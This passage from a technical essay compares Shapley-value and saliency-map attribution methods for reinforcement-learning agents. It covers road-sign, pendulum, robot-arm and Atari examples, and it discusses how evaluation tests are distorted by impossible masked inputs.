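| When the vehicle turns right | $p$ | $q$ | Direction | Distance |
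|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the direction is "right" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| If the distance is 10 miles | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| If either of these holds | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only if both hold | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mostly by direction when they conflict | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Conditional replacement gives 0.25 to each entry in all five cases. A supporter of marginal replacement will argue that its scores in the top two rows correctly identify the entry that the network reads. A critic will answer that no journey could reveal which entry the network reads, and that in a trained network $p$ and $q$ may be arbitrary results of its starting weights.

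Both are right, and this follows from the zero rule itself. A policy ignores the distance if its output would stay the same when the distance changed and the direction didn't. Testing that would take the signs "right, 2 miles" and "left, 10 miles", and neither exists, so the rule can't be applied from the vehicle's behaviour alone.

The third and fourth rows have the same scores, although one vehicle would turn right at both contradictory signs and the other at neither. This is because the score depends on $p$ and $q$ only through their difference, $p - q$. In a case this small, an engineer would learn more from looking at $p$ and $q$ directly.

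### A robot arm and a lever

Causal SHAP, which Heskes and colleagues introduced in 2020, samples features so that changing one also affects the features it causes. A feature then gets credit for both its direct effect on the network's output and its indirect effect through other features. The analyst has to specify the causal order of the features.

On the road sign, neither entry causes the other, so causal SHAP would give the same scores as marginal replacement if the analyst specified this correctly. If the analyst instead claimed that the direction causes the distance, setting the direction to "right" would also set the distance to 10 miles. The direction's score would become $(2-q)/4$ and the distance's $q/4$. The direction would always get at least 0.25, even if the network used only the distance. Placing a feature early in the causal ordering therefore tends to raise its score.

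*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compares causal SHAP with KernelSHAP on a real robot arm that had to move a lever from one random angle to another. The arm's network received eight features: three joint angles, the gap between the gripper's fingers, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. It output movements for the three joints and a command to open or close the gripper. The joint angles largely determine where the gripper is, so they overlap with the two distances.

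After training the agent in simulation, Remman and colleagues recorded 15 episodes on the real arm and chose three moments to explain, in which the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever. Episodes without these moments supplied the background data. They gave causal SHAP the following order:

1. the target angle
2. the three joint angles
3. the gripper gap and the two distances
4. the lever's present angle

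KernelSHAP generally gave more credit to the distances, and causal SHAP to the joint angles. The contrast was clearest while the arm was pulling, when the two distances made up more than half of KernelSHAP's total for three of the four outputs. During the grasp, however, one joint angle scored about the same with both methods, and another got a larger score from KernelSHAP than from causal SHAP for one of the movements.

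Remman and colleagues acknowledge that the ordering misdescribes the arm in two places. The target angle affects none of the other features, but the software required a position for it, so they put it first to stop the others' effects from flowing through it. The software also had no way to make the joint angles affect the distances without affecting the gripper gap, so the ordering treats the joint angles as a cause of the gap, which they needn't be. The first inaccuracy probably did little harm, since the target angle scored about the same with both methods. They offer no similar check on the second.

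They conclude that causal SHAP can agree better with human intuition, but the study had no participants, so the intuition was their own. They argue mainly that the network's outputs move the joints, and that it is hard to control something without knowing where it is. This is a good reason for a controller to need the joint angles, but it doesn't show that this network relied on them more than on the distances, which also contain a good deal of information about the arm's position.

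During the grasp, causal SHAP gave the lever's present angle the lowest score overall, which Remman and colleagues call "curious" because the arm has to know where the lever is to grasp it. They suggest that some of its credit went to features earlier in the causal ordering. This could also explain the joint angles' high scores. The study shows that a causal ordering can noticeably change an explanation of a real robot's behavior, but it can't show which explanation is better.

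### Marginal replacement without the impossible states

Taufiq and colleagues tried to keep the causal argument for marginal replacement and drop the impossible inputs. Two of the three, Blöbaum and Minorics, had also written the 2019 paper with Janzing. In the simplest case, their method, ManifoldShap, draws the missing features as marginal replacement does, then discards every combination outside a chosen region $Z$:

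$$f_Z(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi\big((s_C, S_{\bar{C}}),\, a\big) \,\big|\, (s_C, S_{\bar{C}}) \in Z\big].$$

If $Z$ contains only the two real road signs, the method discards the two contradictory ones. Each entry then gets 0.25, as with conditional replacement, even if the vehicle uses only the direction.

The two methods give different results once the vehicle also meets the third junction from the earlier example, where the sign reads "right, 2 miles" and the vehicle turns right. For the left turn at "left, 2 miles", conditional replacement gave the direction a credit of 0.58 and the distance 0.08, while ManifoldShap gives them 0.67 and 0. Two of the three signs point right, so when only the distance of 2 miles is known, ManifoldShap draws "right" two times in three, and both of the possible signs are real. The chance of a left turn is therefore 1/3, the same as when nothing is known, so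 the distance gets no credit. The third junction adds the evidence that was missing before, because one pair of real signs now differs only in direction and another pair only in distance.

In a test with two features whose correlation was 0.85, the true function used only the first. Taufiq and colleagues counted how often each method ranked the unused feature higher, over 500 data points:

| Method | Original function | Function altered outside the region |
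|---|---|---|
| Interventional, no restriction | 0% | over 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

Conditional replacement ranked the unused feature first for more than 30 per cent of points, even on the original function. ManifoldShap was the best of the methods on the altered function but lost a little accuracy on the original one. The size of the region $Z$ controls this trade-off. A larger region brings the scores closer to the unrestricted ones but also makes them depend more on the model's behaviour on unusual inputs.

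Taufiq and colleagues also built a classifier for criminal-justice records that used only race on realistic data and two irrelevant columns on unrealistic data. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an irrelevant column first. The other methods, including conditional replacement, ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race. The irrelevant columns had been made to correlate with race, and conditional replacement splits credit among correlated features.

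The method needs some draws to fall inside $Z$, and exact equations prevent this. If the pendulum's sine is 0.8, a cosine drawn from a continuous range has no chance of being exactly 0.6 or −0.6. An analyst has to widen the circle into a band, which lets some impossible states back in. A narrow band reduces their effect. For the controllers $g$ and $h$ from the previous section, keeping $x^2 + y^2$ within 0.01 of 1 keeps their outputs within 0.05 of each other. But a band this narrow discards most of the draws, and a steeper controller would need an even narrower one.

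*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* proposes a different compromise. It multiplies the model's output by the density of the data, so that unlikely inputs count for little. The zero rule then guarantees a score of zero only for a feature that affects neither the model's output nor the density. Taufiq and colleagues object that the scores explain the product instead of the model. In their counterexample, the features are two independent standard normal variables and the output is $e^{x_1^2/2}$. As $x_1$ moves away from zero, the density falls by the same factor as the output rises. The product therefore depends only on $x_2$, and $x_1$ gets a score of zero even though it is the only feature the model uses.

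### Scoring dependent features together

An analyst can also group dependent features and give them a single score. If direction and distance count as one feature, "the sign", its score for the right turn is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. This score doesn't depend on $p$ or $q$, because the sign is either fully known or replaced as a whole by another real sign. Marginal and conditional replacement therefore give the same score.

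The pendulum works in much the same way. If the cosine and sine form one group and the speed stands alone, marginal replacement always takes the cosine and sine from the same moment. It may still pair an angle with a speed the agent rarely has at that angle, but every input is a possible state. The analyst has to form the group before calculating the scores. Adding the separate marginal scores of the cosine and sine afterwards isn't enough, because the calculation for the speed has already used impossible pairs, and that error carries over into the total for the other two.

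Grouping dependent features loses detail, and often so many features depend on each other that it doesn't help. On the robot arm, the joint angles belong in the same group as the distances, and while the gripper holds the lever, the gripper's position also depends on the lever's angle. Nearly everything except the target angle ends up in one group, and the explanation shows little more than that the arm responds to its situation. In an Atari game, a strict grouping could put most of the screen into a single feature. Grouping suits cases like the cosine and sine, where a few numbers describe one thing that people already have a name for.

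### Matching the score to the question

The choice is easier when the task is specific. Suppose an engineer wants to disconnect the distance reader from a finished vehicle and feed its network a constant 2 miles. At the first junction, the network will then receive "right, 2 miles", a sign that never occurred before, and $p$ is the probability that the vehicle still turns correctly. Marginal replacement suits this kind of debugging because the engineer is about to break the dependence between the features. A conditional score of 0.25 for the distance could lead the engineer to keep a part that the network ignores.

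If the engineer will train a new vehicle's network from scratch, the old network's $p$ and $q$ don't matter. The engineer needs to know that either entry alone identifies the correct turn, which the equal conditional scores reflect. Conditional scores also suit a pedestrian who wants to predict the vehicle's turn from the sign, or an investigator who wants to know what its behaviour on the road depends on.

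A causal ordering is useful to someone who plans to change the environment rather than the input, for example by moving a joint of the arm, which also changes the distances. The ordering is only as reliable as the analyst's knowledge of what causes what.

Although the zero rule guarantees a marginal score of zero for any feature the network ignores, a feature with a score of zero may still affect the output, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. To be sure that a network ignores an input, an engineer should vary that input directly, over all the combinations of inputs the network might receive once the sensor is gone.

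## Whether attributions can be tested without impossible inputs

An engineer who has chosen the right kind of score for a question still needs to know whether a method computes it well. For a trained agent, there is usually no correct answer to compare the result with. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) points out that the systems people fully understand, such as decision trees, are too simple to need explaining. Nobody knows the true reasons behind a deep network's output, so a saliency map can look convincing and still be wrong.

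Researchers usually test an attribution by removing the features it ranks highest and measuring how much the output changes. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as the common approach for agents, where a larger fall in performance is taken as a sign of a better explanation. But removing features creates the same kind of impossible inputs as perturbation-based attribution does. If an agent plays badly because its network responds poorly to a hole in the screen, the test still counts the fall in performance as evidence for the explanation.

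An analyst can avoid this problem by checking that an attribution's scores add up to the difference between the output on the real state and the baseline output, which doesn't require mixing values from different states. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods that guarantee this sum pass trivially. In the road sign example, marginal and conditional Shapley values both add up to 0.5, so the check can't show which is better.

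### How the fill affects the usual tests

Insertion and deletion tests start from a ranking of the $N$ pixels in a frame $s$. Let $r$ be the reference value. Let $u_k$ be the frame that keeps the $k$ highest-ranked pixels and shows $r$ everywhere else, and let $v_k$ be the frame that shows $r$ at those $k$ pixels and keeps the rest. For the agent's chosen action $a$,

$$\text{insertion} = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{k=0}^{N}\pi(u_k,a), \qquad \text{deletion} = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{k=0}^{N}\pi(v_k,a).$$

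Only the untouched frame, which is both $u_N$ and $v_0$, is certain to be a possible state. Nearly all the other frames mix the game's pixels with the fill. Masked-input accuracy uses a single mixture, $s \odot m + r \odot (1-m)$ for a mask $m$, and measures how often the agent still takes its original action.

An invented example shows why the choice of $r$ can decide the result. Suppose an agent moves left with probability 0.9, and erasing parts of the screen changes that probability as follows:

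| Region erased | Black fill | Grey fill |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Score display | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A method that erases one region at a time with black fill ranks the ball first, while the same method with grey fill ranks the score display first. In a deletion test with black fill, removing regions in the black method's order lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5 to 0.3, an average of 0.57. The grey method's order averages 0.67, which is worse. When the test uses grey fill, the black method averages 0.67 and the grey method 0.53. In both deletion and insertion tests, each method scores better than the other when the test uses its own fill.

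This advantage is built into the deletion test. If a method scores each feature by how far the chosen action's probability falls when $r$ replaces it, replacing its top feature gives the lowest possible $\pi(v_1,a)$ at the first step, however strangely the agent behaves on that input. A method that scores with a different fill has no such guarantee. A learned mask can gain a similar advantage, since VisionMask's training uses the same overlay formula as the accuracy test.

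Zuo and colleagues noticed a related problem in their robustness test, which altered each frame slightly and measured the largest change in the saliency map relative to the change in the frame. Lower scores were better. RISE came first in all six environments, with 1.9 per cent in Super Mario Bros. compared with 38.0 per cent for VisionMask. They attributed this to RISE using the same type of perturbation as the test. RISE's nearly uniform maps may be another reason, because a map that gave every pixel the same score in every frame would be perfectly stable but would not show which pixels mattered.

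### Five methods on four Atari games

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) was by its own account the first computational comparison of how faithfully different saliency maps represent an agent. It tested Greydanus's blur, SARFA, RISE, LIME and occlusion with black or grey squares on deep Q-networks that played Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, using 1,000 states from each game.

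The researchers first tested whether the maps depended on what the networks had learned. Starting from the output layer, they replaced each layer's weights with random ones and compared the new maps with the originals. A map that barely changes can't reflect the replaced weights. Greydanus's maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, although this layer most directly affects the agent's choice. Replacing the blur with black made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action, instead of all the outputs together, largely fixed the problem. LIME also did badly on one of the three similarity measures, probably because it divides the screen into the same regions whatever the weights are.

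This test compares maps without further removals. It can detect a method that ignores the network, but it can't show that a map is right. An agent's response to impossible inputs also depends on its weights, so a map that reflects only arbitrary behaviour on those inputs would still change when the weights change, and would pass the test.

For the insertion test, Huber, Limmer and André used the chosen action's Q-value to test how well a map explains the agent's estimate of its situation. They used the action's advantage, here its Q-value minus the average Q-value over all actions, to test how well the map explains the choice. They ran each version with black fill and with random noise. The table shows the winner in each test, with the score of a random pixel order in brackets. Occlusion and SARFA both used black in this comparison.

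| Output and fill | Ms. Pac-Man | Breakout | Frostbite | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | LIME 1.11 (0.56) |
| Q-value, noise | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) |
| Advantage, black | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) |
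| Advantage, noise | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) | Random order (0.40) | Random order (0.89) |

SARFA was the best method for explaining the choice of action in three of the four games with black fill, but it did worse than a random order in all four with noise. When the researchers switched SARFA to a blur, its score with noise rose to 1.12 in Ms. Pac-Man and 0.73 in Frostbite, but its scores with black fell to about the level of a random order. They had tuned every method's settings on the insertion test, using ten states, so the comparison favoured methods that suit this test.

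Another problem with the Q-value scores is that they reward a map for pushing the agent's estimate far above its real value, which has little to do with explaining that value. Huber, Limmer and André divided each Q-value by the one for the real frame, so every curve ends at 1. A map that restored the real value with its first few pixels and kept it there would score about 1. Occlusion's score of 3.08 in Ms. Pac-Man means the agent valued the partly black screens at about three times the real screen on average, and in Frostbite it valued them at more than five times. Some of this may be sensible, since a maze without ghosts is safer, and real values close to zero can also inflate the ratio.

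Huber, Limmer and André concluded that each method can be used to answer a narrower question than "what mattered most?" In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, SARFA with black fill can show which objects' presence affected the choice, because black is close to the background. This is a fair reading of SARFA's results, but it holds only if the fill produces something close to a possible state.

Later results don't support a general ranking either. In the 2025 test by Zuo and colleagues, SARFA beat RISE on deletion in Ms. Pac-Man (18.8 per cent against 26.2) but did much worse on insertion (15.6 against 45.7). Their agent was trained with a different learning algorithm, so this doesn't contradict the earlier benchmark, but it shows that two standard tests can rank the same two methods in opposite orders on one agent.

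### Rebuilding the agent's action

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested attributions without removing any more features after computing them. They computed each feature's attribution for every action and counted the feature as a vote for the action with its highest score. For example, a pellet to the west of Pac-Man might count as a vote for "west". The action with the most votes is the reconstruction, and the *agreement* is the share of frames in which it matches the agent's real action.

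Distant features often had high scores although erasing them rarely changed the agent's action, so Chen and colleagues limited the vote to features within a certain distance of the agent. They measured distance in steps for Pac-Man and in intervening bricks for Breakout. They chose the limit that gave the highest agreement. The frames came from 20 or 30 matches per game. In the table, "erasing" means setting one feature or object at a time to zero.

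| Game | Erasing | SARFA | Gradient | Smoothed gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, location grids | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Pac-Man, images | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Space Invaders | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Breakout | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Erasing did best in three of these four games. A second voting rule, which gave nearby features more weight instead of setting a limit, raised erasing's agreement on the Pac-Man grids to 0.68. Agreement may have been so much higher there because the input marks each pellet's position with a 1, so changing it to 0 can remove the pellet cleanly. Chen and colleagues say the reason is that the features were better defined, and the data fit both explanations.

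Agreement uses only frames that the agent visited, which is an improvement over insertion and deletion. However, the attributions that produce the votes still come from altered inputs, and the voting can hide the resulting errors. Suppose the action probabilities are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and erasing an irrelevant object changes them to 0.59, 0.24 and 0.17 only because the altered input disturbs the network. The chosen action loses the most probability, so the object counts as a vote for it. If erasing each object has this effect, agreement is perfect even though none of the objects influenced the choice. This effect may partly explain why Chen and colleagues found higher agreement for attributions based on probabilities than for those based on raw Q-values.

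The scores are also hard to judge without a baseline. If an agent goes left in 40 per cent of frames, always guessing "left" would give an agreement of 0.40. A low score may also result from the voting rule, since features that act jointly, such as the braking vehicle's sensors, don't combine by majority vote.

The methods ranked differently in the later Atari benchmark than in Chen and colleagues' test. With black fill, SARFA was generally better than occlusion at explaining the choice of action in the benchmark, but erasing beat SARFA in three of the four games in Chen and colleagues' test. Researchers have since replaced the vote with trained models, such as ReShap's decision trees, which copy the agent more closely but no longer test the attributions.

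### Retraining the agent

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a different remedy for image classifiers, called ROAR (remove and retrain). The analyst removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new classifier on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Since the new classifier has trained on images altered in the same way, a fall in accuracy is more likely to mean that the removed pixels held useful information.

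The objection to retraining is that it produces a different network from the one the attribution describes, and Engelhardt's Hopper robot shows how much this can matter. A removal test would classify each of the robot's features as essential, because the original agent collapsed without it. A retraining test would classify most of them as dispensable, which is correct for the retrained agent but not for the original.

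ROAR also can't check the marginal scores for the road sign, because it measures whether the removed features contained information that the remaining ones lack. A new vehicle needs only one of the two entries, so removing either one doesn't harm its driving, whichever entry the original vehicle used.

Masking a feature may not remove the information it carries. If a saliency method selects the ball for masking in every frame of Pong, the patch covering the ball still marks its position, and a retrained agent can learn to follow the patch. The result would wrongly suggest that the ball hardly matters. The retrained agent may also have a different policy and visit different states, so the researcher has to decide which agent's states to mask and which agent's attributions to use in those states.

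Beylier and colleagues faced the same limitation when they retrained their simulated arm with buttons that moved. The new agents had significantly higher saliency on the buttons, as expected if the original agents had relied on the buttons staying still. But the new agents were much worse at the task, with an average score of −4.5 compared with 76.4. Because their attributions come from agents still struggling with a harder problem, they are only indirect evidence about the original agents.

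### Training on masked inputs from the start

Peter Hase and colleagues suggested in 2021 including masked inputs in a model's original training so that later tests don't use unfamiliar inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly defines an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict the effects of altering the input and the model's training covered such altered inputs. By this definition, Greydanus's maps of ordinary Atari agents aren't faithful even if they predict the effect of every blur perfectly.

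The objection to retraining does not apply if the engineer deploys the agent that trained on masked inputs, because the test and the explanation then concern the same agent. It still applies when the agent to be explained already exists. Masking during training may also reduce performance or make the agent rely on more features than it otherwise would.

This kind of training also favours one side of the dispute over credit. A network that learns to predict an agent's action probabilities from masked states, as FastSVERL's does, approximates the conditional average, which is the average of those probabilities over all states that match the visible features. An insertion test on it therefore measures the information in those features. An agent that learns by reward would instead learn the best action for a partial view, which can differ from the average of its actions over the matching states.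 For example, at a fork where the obstacle may be on either side, it might learn to stop, although it never stops when it can see everything.

### Agents with a known dependence

Researchers can sometimes check attributions against a known answer by building an agent that relies on a particular feature. Greydanus and colleagues' hint pixels are an early example and, as Maier and colleagues note, the only case in which Greydanus's team verified its saliency maps. For classifiers, researchers can plant an artificial feature in a dataset and check whether attributions find it. Huber, Limmer and André doubt that this transfers easily to agents, because there is no ready dataset to alter and it is unclear how a planted feature should affect long-term decisions. Greydanus and colleagues avoided both problems by training their agents to copy an expert.

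Designing the reward is a less reliable way to create a known dependence. Beylier and colleagues trained agents on versions of Pong with a second ball. In one version, the second ball gave no reward, and in another, the agent gained reward each time the second ball bounced off its paddle. They then gave 20 agents of each type 100 trials in which the agent could reach either ball but not both.

Agents mostly went for the ball with the higher saliency, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change their preference. Agents from the version with the unrewarded ball still had some saliency on it, and still sometimes went for it. A researcher who had inferred the correct answer from the reward would have judged those saliency maps wrong, although the agents' behaviour supported them. The game itself produced every frame in the trials, so this is good evidence that doesn't rely on artificial fills.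 It is fairly coarse, however, because it concerns an agent's general preference between two objects and not the reason for a particular move.

Even knowing which inputs the agent depends on doesn't settle how to divide credit among them. If an engineer builds the vehicle to ignore the distance, conditional replacement still gives the distance a score of 0.25. Whether that is an error depends on what the score is for, which an analyst has to decide before the test because the result can't settle it.

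Maier and colleagues offer a more complex test object with a known mechanism. They rebuilt the Atari console in software that also supplies gradients, and its memory and screens exactly matched those of an existing emulator in all 64 games they tested. An analyst can ask which byte of the program or which joystick signal affects a pixel, then check the answer against how the console works. But a method that explains the console correctly might still fail on an agent whose training never determined how it should respond to a half-erased screen. So far, Maier and colleagues have shown only that gradient methods can run on the rebuilt console, with one worked study of how the joystick affects the screen.

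### Checking predictions in possible states

Researchers can also test an explanation by checking whether it predicts what the agent will do in situations that weren't used to produce it. Atrey and colleagues tested saliency-based claims this way but had to write each hypothesis by hand. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, automated the process for three agents in Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. One agent sought diamonds, one collected items and one avoided attacking monsters. Because the agents' aims differ so much, an evaluator can't predict their behavior well from general knowledge of the game alone.

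Kim and colleagues have a language model read an explanation, propose five changes to the current state and predict the agent's action after each. They then run the agent on the changed states, and the score is the number of correct predictions.

Kim and colleagues compared several ways of turning attributions, counterfactuals, notable episodes and edited states into written explanations. Across 41 scenarios, the raw output of these tools led to correct predictions 20 per cent of the time. When another language model wrote a structured explanation from that output, the explanation read much better, but predictions were correct 17 per cent of the time. Their own method, which first checks each claim by editing the state and running the agent, reached 46 per cent.

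The low figures are a reason not to trust an explanation just because it is fluent, but they don't isolate the quality of the attributions, since the tools also provided other kinds of evidence and the language model may have misread the attributions. Kim and colleagues' method selects claims by editing states and is then tested by editing states again, which gives it an advantage similar to using the same fill for attribution and testing. This is more defensible than matching a fill, since the explanation is meant to predict how the agent will respond to changes. But each explanation leads to its own test questions, so cautious claims may get easier questions. Kim and colleagues therefore report a separate score for how informative the explanations are. They also acknowledge that some edits may be invalid, so a simulator should check or generate the changed states before this counts as a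 test without impossible inputs.

People can evaluate attributions by using them to predict an agent's actions. In the study by Iyer and colleagues, participants predicted Ms. Pac-Man's next move about as well from screenshots as from saliency maps. Because the test used real play, impossible test inputs can't explain this disappointing result. A better version would also include a group who see maps made for a different agent. If that group predicts as well as the group who see the agent's own maps, people are learning about the game from the maps, not about the agent.

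### What would separate the positions

No test confined to possible states can confirm every attribution. The pendulum controllers $g$ and $h$ would give identical outputs in any such test, although their marginal scores differ. An analyst can confirm that difference only by running the controllers on impossible inputs or by examining their formulas or weights.

Many features, such as ghosts and pellets, can vary separately within the rules, so attribution methods can be compared fairly on them. A researcher could take several hundred states from agents with different aims and have each method rank the objects by their importance to the chosen action. The simulator would then remove or move objects, alone and in pairs, and redraw all the frames in the agent's stack. The better method is the one whose rankings more closely match the actual changes in the action's probability. The test needs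 moves and pairs because deleting only single objects would repeat the procedure that some methods already use in the simulator to produce their rankings.

If maps made with black, grey and blurred patches all predicted these changes about as well as methods that use only possible states, impossible inputs would do little practical harm in that game, and patches would be the sensible choice because they need less computation. If the patch maps differed from one another and predicted the redrawn states poorly, while the other methods did well, the critics would be right about those agents. For a learned mask, the simulator could keep the highlighted objects and vary everything else that the rules allow. The agent should then usually repeat its action. If it doesn't, the mask worked only because of its fill.

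Conditional scores need a different test because they measure how much information features carry about the agent's action, rather than the effect of removing an object. A researcher could give a separate model only the highest-ranked features of new frames from ordinary play and measure how well it predicts the agent's action. If the conditional estimates are good, the features ranked highest by conditional scores should allow better predictions than those ranked highest by marginal scores. If marginal scores did just as well, the extra work of modelling which values occur together would be hard to justify for that agent.
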